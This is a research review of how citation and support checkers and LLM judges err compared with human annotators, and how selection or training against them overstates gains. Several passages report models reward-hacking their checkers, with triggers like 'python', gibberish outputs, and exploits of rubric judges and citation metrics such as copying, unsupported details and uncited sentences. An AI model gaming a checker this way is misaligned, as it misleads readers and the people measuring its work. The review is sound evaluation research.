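The two scores may not bracket the true gain if the checkers' errors are correlated. Suppose the held-out judge repeats the selecting checker's verdict on a fraction $c$ of statements and judges the rest independently. Its reported gain is then $30.1c + 14.5(1-c)$ points. This matches the true gain at $c = 0.4$. Above that, both scores overstate the gain.

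Measurements of shared error suggest this is a practical worry. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten LLM judges, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. At $c = 0.21$, the judge in the example would show a gain of 17.7 points, still below the true gain. But the correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared error among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Choosing a better judge, or one from another company, may therefore provide less independence than expected.

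In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how shared pretraining affects scores after selection, using reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. They pretrained five copies of a T5 model and fine-tuned each copy five times, varying only the random seed at each stage. The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. When one of them chose the best of $n$ answers, it rated its choices highest. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy rated them lower, and models from other copies rated them lower still. A judge that shares its pretraining with the selecting checker therefore inherits part of the inflation, even if it wasn't used to select the answers.

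A panel of judges doesn't necessarily solve this. In data that Iyengar analysed, at least six of eight LLM judges accepted a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems. Taking a majority vote over nine judge calls on those problems raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. The same procedure helped on a set of difficult science questions.

The lower end of the bracket can fail too. A held-out judge may be stricter about what counts as support, or less accurate on the writing style the training checker favoured. Its $a$ and $b$ then differ between the two sets of answers, even if it shares no errors with the training checker.

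### From selecting answers to training on them

The best-of-four example describes reranking. A trained model answers the test questions without the checker's help, so the checker's chance errors in favor of training answers don't automatically carry over to its test answers.

Random checker errors inflate the score of a reranked system, but not that of a model trained on the selected statements. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the best-of-four statements, and it learns to write statements that the cited text supports 90.7% of the time. If the checker's errors are random, it again accepts 90% of supported statements and 20% of unsupported ones, so the model scores 83.5%. The measured gain of 14.5 points understates the true gain of 20.7 points.

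Real checkers make systematic errors. An entailment model always gives the same verdict for the same text, and it may consistently accept certain kinds of unsupported sentence. The model being trained can learn to write more of these sentences. If it reproduces the mix of statements in its training data, including the false passes, the confirmed share returns to 69%. Reinforcement learning can go further, because it continually draws new samples from the changed model. If false passes are easier to write than supported statements, they can replace them, and the 91.3% that simple selection guarantees no longer applies.

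*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors, mostly in training on mathematics and code. It finds that the distinction between random errors and errors a model can learn to trigger matters more than the overall error rate. Random errors multiply the training signal by $a-b$, the same factor as in the decomposition above, and mostly slow learning down. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do more damage. In one experiment described in the review, a checker for arithmetic answers wrongly accepted responses containing the trigger "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a clean checker. In the same set of experiments, the model did not exploit a trigger that produced a false pass only half the time.

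A checker that is accurate on a fixed test set can still be exploited when a model is trained against it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes one such checker, used for mathematical answers. During reinforcement learning, the model learned to pass it by outputting a single symbol such as "{" or long runs of gibberish, and training eventually collapsed.

Anyone who read a few answers would notice gibberish, so subtler failures are a more likely danger for citations. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found several such failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to write medical and scientific answers that meet lists of criteria, with an LLM judge as the training checker. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the checker had newly begun to credit and counted how many were rejected by all three judges on a separate panel.

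With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the share the panel rejected in medicine rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The panel isn't ground truth and may make the same errors as either checker, but results on an outside medical benchmark were consistent with its judgments. Under the weak checker, the model's score on that benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

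The checkers' mistakes have close parallels in citation checking. In 36% of cases, the checker accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, much as it might pass a sentence whose source supports only half of it. In another 35%, it credited something the answer only implied. For example, it counted a lighthouse tower as a museum because visitors could climb it. The remaining cases were loose matches, such as text on the right topic that lacked the required claim. During training, the model found more errors of these kinds rather than new kinds, and the proportions barely changed over time or between the two checkers.

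However, models don't always learn to exploit an imperfect checker. Gupta and Joshi also describe a study of programming tasks in which overly lenient tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but had almost no effect on accuracy under stricter tests. The number of false passes didn't grow over 800 training steps.

### A test of the decomposition on real summaries

One experiment close to citation training includes human judgments. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a model to summarize news articles, using the same entailment model to reward and score the summaries. That entailment model was the one from Honovich and colleagues' comparison and is closely related to the checker in ALCE. The summaries' entailment score rose from 63.9% to 94.7%. Human raters judged 27.3% of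 the baseline summaries and 56.6% of the trained model's summaries fully attributable to the article.

The gains are 30.7 and 29.3 points, a confirmed share of about 95%. The decomposition suggests that the checker's errors mattered more than this high share implies. If the checker passes supported summaries at least as often as unsupported ones, its false-pass rate on the baseline was at most 64%, the overall pass rate. After training, even if it passed every supported summary, it must have passed at least 88% of the unsupported ones to reach an overall pass rate of 94.7%.

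The real improvement accounts for at most 14.5 of the 30.7 points, because the baseline false-pass rate was at least 50%, which put $a_0 - b_0$ below 0.5. The rest comes from changes in the checker's error rates. The two gains nearly match because a large understatement and a large inflation happened to cancel. A confirmed share near 100% supports the reported size of the gain, but it doesn't show that the checker's error rates stayed the same.

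These figures are approximate because the raters saw only 100 summaries per system, with a margin of error of about 5 points, while the automatic score covers the whole test set. The raters were also told to answer "no" for any slight deviation, which raises the apparent false-pass rate in both conditions. A second model, held closer to its starting point, gained 19.2 points on the checker's score and 11.7 on the raters' score, or 61% as much.

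Roit and colleagues also found that most of the trained model's remaining errors were added details, such as describing a man as the Irish ambassador when the article never mentioned his job. He was in fact an ambassador, and the checker may have accepted the detail because of what it had learned in its own training. In a sample of 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, 27 had dropped a detail. Leaving out a doubtful detail improves attribution but makes the summary less informative.

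### Reward model overoptimization

In these summaries, true support rose along with the score, but that doesn't show whether it would keep rising under stronger optimization. The standard reference on that question is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on those labels, then optimized answers against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

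They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. For best-of-n it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy's own score keeps climbing. For best-of-n, the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Best-of-four is very mild by comparison, with a KL divergence of 0.64 against about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$.

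Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than selecting answers did for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but its gold score peaked higher. Using a larger proxy model or training it on more labels reduced the damage from optimizing against it.

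Their explanation separates two effects, both named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. If both are normally distributed around zero, an answer with proxy score $\hat{x}$ has an expected true score of

$$\hat{x}\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

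The fraction plays the same role as the 69% in the best-of-four example. This kind of noise accounts for part of each gain in the proxy score but never makes the true score fall. The true score's decline after the peak requires extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from, and the proxy's judgments no longer reflect quality.

A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024), extends the result to direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model and is the method that PA-RAG, START and Trust-Align use. It tested DPO and two related methods on summarization, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Quality again rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and the reinforcement learning curve above fitted the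 results well. The models allowed to move furthest often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. Quality fell less in larger models.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of training data to the picture. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the achievable true gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

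where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once labels are the limiting factor, moving further from the original model brings no more real improvement. Because of the logarithm, doubling the useful $K$ requires roughly squaring the number of labels.

### Where citations depart from these models

The best-of-four example treats candidates as independent, but answers to the same question usually draw on the same retrieved passages. If none of those passages contains the needed fact, more sampling won't produce a supported statement of it. In the extreme case, the cited text supports every candidate for 70% of questions and no candidate for the other 30%. The averages match the earlier example, and best-of-four still raises the score from 69.0% to 87.7%. True support stays at 70%, so the confirmed share is zero.

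Real questions are less extreme, because a model given poor passages can make a narrower claim that those passages support. Still, the passages retrieved for ELI5 lacked most of the expected facts, so the problem could be substantial there.

False passes are also concentrated among the hardest questions. If a checker passes 20% of unsupported statements, 9% of the statements it passes are unsupported when the text supports 70% of candidates, but 67% are unsupported when the text supports only 10%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) confirmed the pattern in mathematics by having human experts recheck answers that a checker had passed. The more attempts a model had needed to get an answer accepted, the more likely the answer was to be wrong, and LLM judges underestimated how often this happened. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that in programming tasks, if a wrong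 answer that passes does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of samples for almost all the models was zero.

Training also changes how a model writes. Shorter sentences that stay closer to the source may be easier to check, so the checker wrongly rejects fewer supported statements and the score rises without any change in true support. The same style may also make unsupported statements easier to catch, which lowers the score. Both error rates can therefore change without the model exploiting the checker's errors, and the direction of the net effect can't be determined from theory alone.

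The overoptimization curves also apply only loosely to citation training. They describe reward scores with no upper limit, whereas citation recall can't exceed 100%. Citation training also often includes rewards for correct content, which discourage some of the easiest ways to cheat. The curves show that true quality can fall while a proxy's score rises, but they don't predict how much optimization against a citation checker would cause that fall.

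## Where checkers disagree with people

How far a model can exploit a citation checker depends on which errors the checker makes. Researchers find these errors by comparing the checker's labels with people's labels for the same statements and citations. Most have used answers that were neither selected to satisfy the checker being tested nor written by a model trained to satisfy it.

### Agreement on ordinary answers

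Many of these studies report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two raters agree on a share $p_o$ of items, and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance given how often each uses each label, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The newest tests cover prompted LLM judges, and most show high agreement with human annotators. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators labelled 70 pairs of clinical claims and quotations that the judge, deepseek-v4-flash, had graded as full, partial or no support. The judge's kappa was 0.86 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, compared with 0.85 between the annotators. Whenever the judge and an annotator disagreed, the judge had given the lower grade. Neither annotator found a false pass among the 30 claims the judge graded as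 fully supported, but with so few claims the true false-pass rate could be as high as 10%.

*Verified Misguidance* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini with the majority vote of three annotators, using 200 samples for each of five kinds of citation failure. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.88. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), several current judge models agreed with one annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of 102 claims. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about claims that slightly overstated their source.

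These three studies chose their samples to include set numbers of each verdict, so their agreement rates don't translate directly into error rates on typical answers. The studies may also miss errors made before the judge reaches a verdict. *GANDR* (2026), which audits citations in legal answers, points out that its annotators labelled only the claims its tool had extracted, so they could not notice any claim the tool had dropped.

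The largest comparisons come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Research teams answer the same questions and submit their sets of answers, called runs. Trained NIST assessors then check the first passage each sentence cites and give 1 point if it fully supports the sentence, 0.5 if it partially does and 0 if it doesn't. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the assessors' grades with those of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

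The judge ranked the runs much as the assessors did, and Upadhyay and colleagues consider it a reliable substitute for ranking runs. But it scored nearly every run higher than the assessors did, by about 2 to 31 points. The assessors gave one run 77.8% and another 48.4%, while the judge gave them 82.2% and 79.3%, reducing the difference between the two runs from 29 points to 3.

A judge can also miss an improvement. The assessors gave two runs from one team 57.8% and 69.0%, while the judge gave them 78.3% and 77.2%. The assessors covered only 17 questions, so the figures for individual runs are uncertain. Still, a judge that ranks dozens of systems well can badly misjudge how much one system improves on another.

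GPT-4o was the judge in the 2024 round. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports that it gave the same grade as the human assessors for only 56% of 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages. The assessors found no support in 35% of the pairs, while GPT-4o found none in 18%. With the point values above, the assessors' grades average 53% and GPT-4o's average 64%.

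Some of the disagreement came from errors in the human labels. Thakur and colleagues had another person independently regrade a sample of the disagreements. When the original assessors had not seen GPT-4o's grade, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessors 31%. Assessors sometimes overlooked support in the middle of a passage or seemed to rely on what they already knew. A second language model, LLaMA-3.1-405B, agreed with GPT-4o much more closely (kappa 0.60) than the independent person did (0.29). Some of that extra agreement may come from errors the two models share.

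Most of the published gains relied on older entailment models as checkers. Gao and colleagues compared TRUE with annotators on three systems' answers to questions from ASQA and ELI5. In *WebCiteS*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested entailment models on a dataset of Chinese summaries of web search results. Annotators had refined the summaries and marked which pages support each sentence.

| Study | Checker | What it judged | Accuracy | Kappa |
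|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | TRUE | Citation recall | 85.1% | 0.698 |
| Gao and colleagues | TRUE | Citation precision | 77.6% | 0.525 |
| Deng and colleagues | Multilingual T5 entailment model | Whether a page supports a sentence | 82.3% | 0.648, with sentences split into smaller claims |

The figures for TRUE give a rough estimate of the two rates used in the previous section. TRUE flagged 82.3% of the statements whose citations were insufficient, and 84.2% of the statements it flagged had insufficient citations. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that it passed about 87% of supported statements and 18% of unsupported ones. The best-of-four example assumed 90% and 20%, so it was fairly realistic. One of the three systems had already used TRUE to rerank its answers, so the false-pass rate may be somewhat lower on answers that TRUE did not help select.

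### Partial support

Average accuracy hides large differences between kinds of statement. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) tested nine automatic metrics on 12,681 human-labelled pairs of statements and citations from commercial AI search engines. It measured how often a metric gave the higher score to the better-supported of two random pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. One metric, TRUE, was right 92.6% of the time when comparing full support with no support, 82.3% when comparing full with partial support, and 73.9% when comparing partial with no support. Two metrics based on GPT-3.5 did little better than guessing, but current judges are far more capable.

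Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, found the same weakness in a much larger test, CAQA. They generated 161,000 examples from databases of linked facts and created cases of partial support by deleting one of the facts needed for the answer. All 25 checkers they tested did poorly on these cases. Training on CAQA examples raised most of the language models above 90% on every category, so training can reduce the weakness, at least on examples built the same way.

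Many earlier tests couldn't have detected the problem because they had no label for partial support. Hu and colleagues list AttributionBench, a collection of 17,816 examples, as having only supported and unsupported labels. The test sets for AttrScore, an earlier checker, label claims as supported, contradicted or unaddressed.

Thakur and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes ignored information at the end of a sentence and graded the whole sentence as fully supported. A model trained on a checker's verdicts could gain from such errors by adding unsupported details to supported sentences. In the lighthouse example, a model might write that the lighthouse "closed in 1968 after years of local protest" when the cited passage gives the year but mentions no protest. If the checker overlooks the ending, training won't discourage such additions.

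In 15.1% of the pairs that assessors graded unaided, GPT-4o marked partial support where the assessors marked none. Thakur and colleagues observed that this could happen when the sentence and passage merely shared a theme. A model could therefore also earn half a point per sentence by citing any passage on the right topic.

TRUE has no category for partial support, so a model can also raise its citation precision, without helping readers, by omitting the partly supporting passages that ALCE penalizes unfairly. Gao and colleagues tried prompting ChatGPT to recognize partial support and got poor results.

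### Several passages combined

Some statements are fully supported only when the reader combines several passages. In CAQA, the GPT models did worse when they had to follow a chain of facts or connect facts about the same person or thing. Other open models struggled more when each citation contributed a separate fact.

Deng and colleagues reduced this problem by splitting sentences into smaller claims. For example, "It closed in 1968 because silt had blocked the harbour" would become one claim about the year and another about the cause, and the checker would look for support for each. Splitting raised the share of human-marked citations that the checker found from 73.4% to 82.3%, while its precision stayed at 81.7%.

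In most of these errors, the checker rejects a supported statement, so a model can raise its score by avoiding sentences that combine sources. It might write one sentence about the closure and another about the silt, without connecting them. The checker then passes more of the supported statements (the $\Delta a$ term in the decomposition), but the answer no longer explains why the lighthouse closed.

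How much a model could gain depends on how often its answers combine sources. In the search-engine answers that Zhang and colleagues used, only about 2% of statements needed several citations for full support. The share is probably higher for questions that ask for a comparison or an explanation.

### Context outside the cited passage

A checker may also lack information that a reader would have. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a statement says that some people would allow performance-enhancing drugs in sport. The cited text says that children who train as professional athletes should be allowed to take "the same drugs" as professionals. Human annotators marked the statement as fully supported, but TRUE gave it only 0.055 out of 1, probably because the excerpt doesn't say which drugs it means.

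Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) make the broadest criticism of this approach in *CiteEval*. They argue that checking whether the cited text entails a statement is a poor way to judge whether the citation is good. In their sample, 13% of sentences had no retrieved passage as their source because they repeated the user's question, drew a conclusion from an earlier sentence, or relied on the model's own knowledge.

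Their other main objection is that an entailment model is given only the passages that the answer cites. It gives full marks for citing a film script about Newton's first law even if the search also returned a physics textbook. If the best available passage supports only part of a statement, the checker may give no credit for citing it, although citing it is more useful than citing nothing.

Xu and colleagues asked annotators to rate the citations in each sentence from 1 to 5, then compared automatic scores with those ratings across 1,000 answers. For individual sentences, the correlation was 0.41 for citation recall calculated with TRUE, 0.61 for the GPT-4o version of recall used in LongBench-Cite, and 0.73 for their own GPT-4o method. For whole answers, the correlations were 0.22, 0.53 and 0.67.

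TRUE's low correlations don't show that it is usually wrong about support, because the annotators also considered the credibility of sources and redundant citations, which TRUE was never meant to assess. Xu and colleagues' method follows the same guidelines as the annotators, which gives it an advantage. Correlations also tend to be low when ratings vary little, and 62% of sentences received the top rating.

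Some ways of exploiting missing context are harmless, such as repeating a name instead of writing "it". Others make the answer less useful to the reader. For example, a model could avoid calculations or drop the sentence that draws a conclusion from the evidence.

According to Xu and colleagues, the LongBench-Cite method gives full marks to every sentence that needs no citation, so a long answer can score well by including many of them. They suggest this may be why the two LongCite models, which were fine-tuned for citation, beat proprietary models on LongBench-Cite but not on Xu and colleagues' own measure. The LongCite models wrote almost nine sentences per answer and left more than 40% of them uncited.

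### Strictness about wording

Checkers also differ from people in how much rewording they accept. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a statement lists wrist splints, anti-inflammatory medication and surgery as treatments for carpal tunnel syndrome. The cited text says early treatment can often relieve symptoms without surgery, but names neither splints nor medication. The annotators found no support for the statement, but TRUE scored it 0.52. Thakur and colleagues report that GPT-4o confused police with security specialists. A model can exploit this leniency by making claims that sound like the source but go beyond it.

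The clinical judge and GPT-5.2 tended to be too strict instead. Strict judges are safer to train with because they give the model fewer false passes to learn from. They can still exaggerate a gain if they reject accurate paraphrases and training moves the model closer to the original wording, as training did for Huang and colleagues' models.

### Copying and uncited sentences

The simplest way to stay close to a source is to copy it. Besides the two-sentence answers described earlier, Gao and colleagues tried returning the entire top passage with a citation to itself, and it scored 99.4% on both citation measures. They argue that ALCE exposes such shortcuts because it also measures fluency and correctness:

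| Answer on ASQA | Fluency | Correctness | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.6 | 40.4% | 73.6% |
| Whole top passage | 20.8 | 35.1% | 99.4% |
| First two sentences of the top passage | 67.2 | 18.9% | 98.7% |

Each shortcut clearly fails only one of the two tests. Copying the whole passage lowers correctness by just five points, so detecting it depends on the fluency score, MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of answers resembles human writing and is sensitive to length. Human answers in ASQA average 65 words, so a 100-word passage is noticeably longer. In ELI5 they average 131 words, and GPT-4's ordinary answers scored only 38.4 for fluency, so a low score there isn't good evidence of copying.

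The correctness score is a stronger defence on ELI5, where the top passage covered 3.0% of the expected facts and ChatGPT's answers covered 12.0%. Gao and colleagues did not test an answer made by taking the best sentence from each of several passages. Such an answer could be about the right length and include more of the expected facts, so it would be harder to detect.

A TREC 2025 run called "no-llm-refined" shows the pattern that ALCE's defence relies on. It had the highest support score from both the assessors (84.4%) and the judge (95.2%), but came last among the 20 runs whose content assessors checked, with 6% of the essential facts compared with 39% for the best run. Upadhyay and colleagues don't describe how the run produced its answers, so it may not have copied them.

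Milder copying is easier to miss. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, mT5-Large, on human-checked summaries. By their automatic measure, the retrieved text supported 90.3% of the model's sentences, more than for any other model, and they attribute this mainly to copying. Its content score was 45.9%, against 49.1% to 52.8% for the larger fine-tuned models. The gap is only a few points, and a smaller model might have scored lower even without copying.

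Copying also limits what human annotation of citations can reveal. The cited passage supports a sentence copied from it, so annotators would pass it too. The share they confirm could be close to 100% even if the answers had become less useful. To detect this, annotators or an independent measure must also assess the content of the answers.

A model can also exploit the rules about which sentences need citations. ALCE gives an uncited sentence a recall of zero, which penalizes introductions and conclusions. Deng and colleagues wanted to excuse an uncited sentence if the rest of the answer entails it. Under a simple version of that rule, a model could write "Carrow Point has the oldest lighthouse on the coast" and "No lighthouse on the coast is older than the one at Carrow Point". Each sentence entails the other, so neither would need a citation.

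They closed this loophole by letting only sentences with citations excuse others. The two lighthouse sentences then score zero unless they have their own citations.

### Why agreement on ordinary answers is not enough

Wu and colleagues defended TRUE by citing its agreement with people in ALCE. That agreement is an average over the kinds of statement that ordinary answers contain, and training can change how common each kind is.

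Suppose TRUE's false-pass rate of about 18% combines two kinds of unsupported statement. One in ten has an unsupported detail at the end, and the checker passes 80% of these. It passes 11% of the rest. The average is

$$0.1 \times 0.80 + 0.9 \times 0.11 \approx 0.18.$$

If training makes the first kind account for half of the unsupported statements, the false-pass rate rises to about 46%. Retesting the checker on the original answers would still show 85% accuracy, because neither has changed.

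Deng and colleagues showed that letting a checker choose citations can raise the scores it gives. They scored human-refined summaries twice, once with annotators' citations and once with citations chosen by the automatic checker. Without splitting sentences into smaller claims, the checker rated 84.8% of sentences as fully supported with the annotators' citations and 90.3% with its own. With splitting, the figures were 87.3% and 93.1%.

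The sentences were identical in both cases, so the difference of between five and six points came entirely from the citations. Some of it may reflect better citations, because the checker may have found supporting pages that the annotators missed. The rest comes from using the same checker to score citations it had already accepted. PA-RAG's repair procedure selects citations in a similar way and then trains a model on the results.

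Agreement with people on ordinary answers still helps in choosing a checker, because a checker that often disagrees with them there is unlikely to do better on optimized answers. Measuring its error rates on optimized answers requires people to label those answers too.

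## What human annotators found in the improved answers

In ALCE's reranking experiment, Gao and colleagues had people judge both ChatGPT's ordinary answers and the answers TRUE selected as the best of four. TRUE scored the same answers, so we can calculate what share of the improvement measured by TRUE the human judges confirmed.

### Reranked answers

The annotators came from Surge AI, a data-labelling company. To measure recall, they read each statement with all the passages it cited and decided whether the passages fully supported it. To measure precision, they rated each citation's support for the statement as full, partial or none. A citation counted as precise if its statement passed the recall test and the citation gave at least partial support. This rule gives more credit for partial support than ALCE's automatic rule does.

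| Measure | TRUE: ordinary → reranked | Gain | Annotators: ordinary → reranked | Gain | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA recall | 75.3 → 83.9 | 8.6 | 74.7 → 79.3 | 4.6 | 53% |
| ELI5 recall | 52.8 → 63.0 | 10.2 | 50.8 → 59.7 | 8.9 | 87% |
| ASQA precision | 74.4 → 80.8 | 6.4 | 76.6 → 81.9 | 5.3 | 83% |
| ELI5 precision | 50.4 → 60.6 | 10.2 | 52.4 → 60.6 | 8.2 | 80% |

The annotators' scores rose on all four measures, but TRUE's scores rose more on each one. Although the system selected answers for recall alone, precision also rose, probably because a citation can count as precise only if the statement it is attached to passes the recall test.

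The annotators also judged answers from Vicuna-13B, an open model that cited much less well than ChatGPT. Nobody had used TRUE to select either model's ordinary answers, so comparing them shows how well TRUE measures a difference without selection. On ASQA, ChatGPT's recall was 25.0 points higher according to TRUE and 23.1 points higher according to the annotators. Across both datasets and both measures, the difference according to the annotators was 92% to 103% of the difference according to TRUE. The annotators confirmed a smaller share of the gain from reranking, as one would expect if selection had favoured answers that TRUE scored too highly. However, the difference between the models was also much larger than that gain, which makes its confirmed share less sensitive to noise.

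With TRUE's estimated error rates and the starting scores in the table, the best-of-n formula from earlier predicts a confirmed share for recall of about 70% on each dataset. The observed shares were 53% and 87%. Across both datasets, the annotators confirmed 13.5 of 18.8 points, or 72%. The close match may be partly luck, and it isn't an independent test of the formula because the error rates come from the same round of annotation.

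#### How precise the shares are

Gao and colleagues sampled 100 examples "from ASQA and ELI5", which could mean 100 from each or 100 in total. Either way, the sample is small for measuring gains of five to ten points. If recall has a standard deviation of 35 points across answers, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 answers in each average, and about 7 with 50. Comparing answers to the same questions probably reduces the error somewhat, but the 4.6-point gain on ASQA is still hard to distinguish from no gain. The difference between 53% and 87% is therefore weak evidence that TRUE is less reliable on ASQA than on ELI5.

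TRUE and the annotators scored the same answers, so the comparison between them is more precise than either gain alone. An unusually easy set of questions, for example, would tend to raise both scores. TRUE's gain was larger on all four measures, but the measures aren't independent because precision depends on recall.

TRUE measured larger gains on the full benchmark of 1,000 questions per dataset than on the annotated sample. Recall rose by 11.2 points on ASQA (73.6% to 84.8%) and by 18.2 on ELI5 (51.1% to 69.3%). Reranking therefore helped less than usual on the questions in the annotated sample, especially those from ELI5. The annotators' 8.9-point gain and TRUE's 18.2-point gain describe different answers, so their ratio doesn't show how much of the ELI5 gain was real. The annotators might have found a larger gain on the full benchmark.

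#### What Gao and colleagues concluded

Gao and colleagues interpret the result as confirmation that reranking improves citations. They point out that TRUE's scores were very close to the annotators' except on the reranked answers, which had been chosen using the automatic recall score. They conclude that improvements on ALCE's citation measures lead to improvements that people prefer. Every human score rose, which supports their conclusion about the direction of the change, but the annotations don't show that the gain was as large as TRUE measured.

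The annotators also rated how helpful and informative each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 3.7 to 3.9 on ASQA and from 3.5 to 3.6 on ELI5, with no significant differences between systems. This suggests that reranking didn't make answers noticeably less useful, but the rating may not be very sensitive. On ELI5, Vicuna's answers received about the same rating as ChatGPT's, although the annotators found that citations fully supported only 13.4% of Vicuna's statements. The automatic measures of correctness fell slightly with reranking, from 40.4% to 40.2% on ASQA and from 12.0% to 11.4% on ELI5.

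These confirmed shares apply to reranking. Under training, the share could be higher or lower, depending on whether the model learns to exploit TRUE's systematic errors.

### Reviews of trained models' errors

To find the confirmed share for training, annotators would need to judge support in a system's answers from before and after preference training, and the same checker would need to have both trained the system and produced its reported scores. None of the human studies described here does this for citations. The closest, the experiment by Roit and colleagues, used news summaries without citations.

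START, PA-RAG and Trust-Align would suit such a study because each uses one entailment model for both training and scoring, and each trains on preference pairs. For Trust-Align, the comparison should cover only questions that both versions of the model answered, because Song and colleagues also train their models to refuse some questions.

Huang and colleagues, who trained with rewards based on TRUE, read answers from their final model to 30 test questions, ten from each ALCE dataset. They sorted the citation errors they found into three types:

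- In 63% of the errors, the model misinterpreted what it cited. Most of these distorted the facts in a single passage, and the rest combined several passages incorrectly.
- In 32%, the model cited an irrelevant passage. For example, it sometimes answered from memory when the search had returned nothing useful, but still attached a citation.
- In 5%, the model took a fact from one passage and cited another.

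The percentages fit a total of 19 errors, divided into 12, 6 and 1. The trained model still made citation errors, including some that would mislead a reader. We can't tell whether training made them more or less common, because Huang and colleagues didn't inspect the distilled model's answers in the same way. The analysis also doesn't separate the errors that TRUE flagged from those it missed. Misinterpretations could plausibly lead to false passes, since a sentence can distort a fact while keeping most of the passage's wording. Recording TRUE's verdict on each misinterpreted passage would have given a first indication of whether the model had learned to produce false passes.

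Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) report a second review in *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning*. It covered only answers in which TRUE had already found a fault. They trained LLaMA-2-13B on about 95,000 automatically generated preference pairs, using a method called APO. To judge support while building the pairs, they used a model from the earlier system Self-RAG, and they scored the results with a different model, TRUE.

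The researchers classified by hand the errors in 50 ASQA answers that TRUE had flagged. Fabrication accounted for 48.4%, incorrect attribution for 26.4%, omissions for 18.7% and faulty combinations of sources for 6.5%. Some fabrications occurred because a retrieved document broke off in the middle and the model tried to complete it.

This sample is useful for deciding what to fix next, but it can't show how often TRUE accepts unsupported statements. The reviewers didn't see any answers that TRUE had accepted in full, which is where the errors would be if the model had learned to satisfy the checker. The four categories also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for cases where TRUE wrongly rejected a statement. Reviewing a random sample of answers without knowing TRUE's verdicts would have revealed both kinds of mistake.

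Li and colleagues also report that training on examples of incorrectly combined sources helped under human evaluation, although removing those examples left TRUE's citation F1 unchanged at 71.2%. If so, TRUE missed an improvement. However, the published error breakdown covers only the final model, so it doesn't show how large the improvement was.

People also evaluated FRONT, but they judged the quotations it copies out before answering rather than the statements in its answers. In *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models*, four annotators checked whether each quotation appeared in the document it was attributed to and rated how much the quotations helped answer the question. Two annotators reviewed each response, with 50 responses per dataset. On average, 94% of the quotations were authentic on ASQA, 92% on ELI5 and 86% on QAMPARI. The helpfulness ratings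 averaged between 3.6 and 4.0 out of 5.

A genuine quotation makes an answer easier to verify, but the answer can still misrepresent it. Suppose FRONT correctly copied "Visitors have climbed the tower since 1985" and then wrote that the tower is a museum. The annotators would have marked the quotation as authentic, and perhaps as helpful, without considering the faulty sentence.

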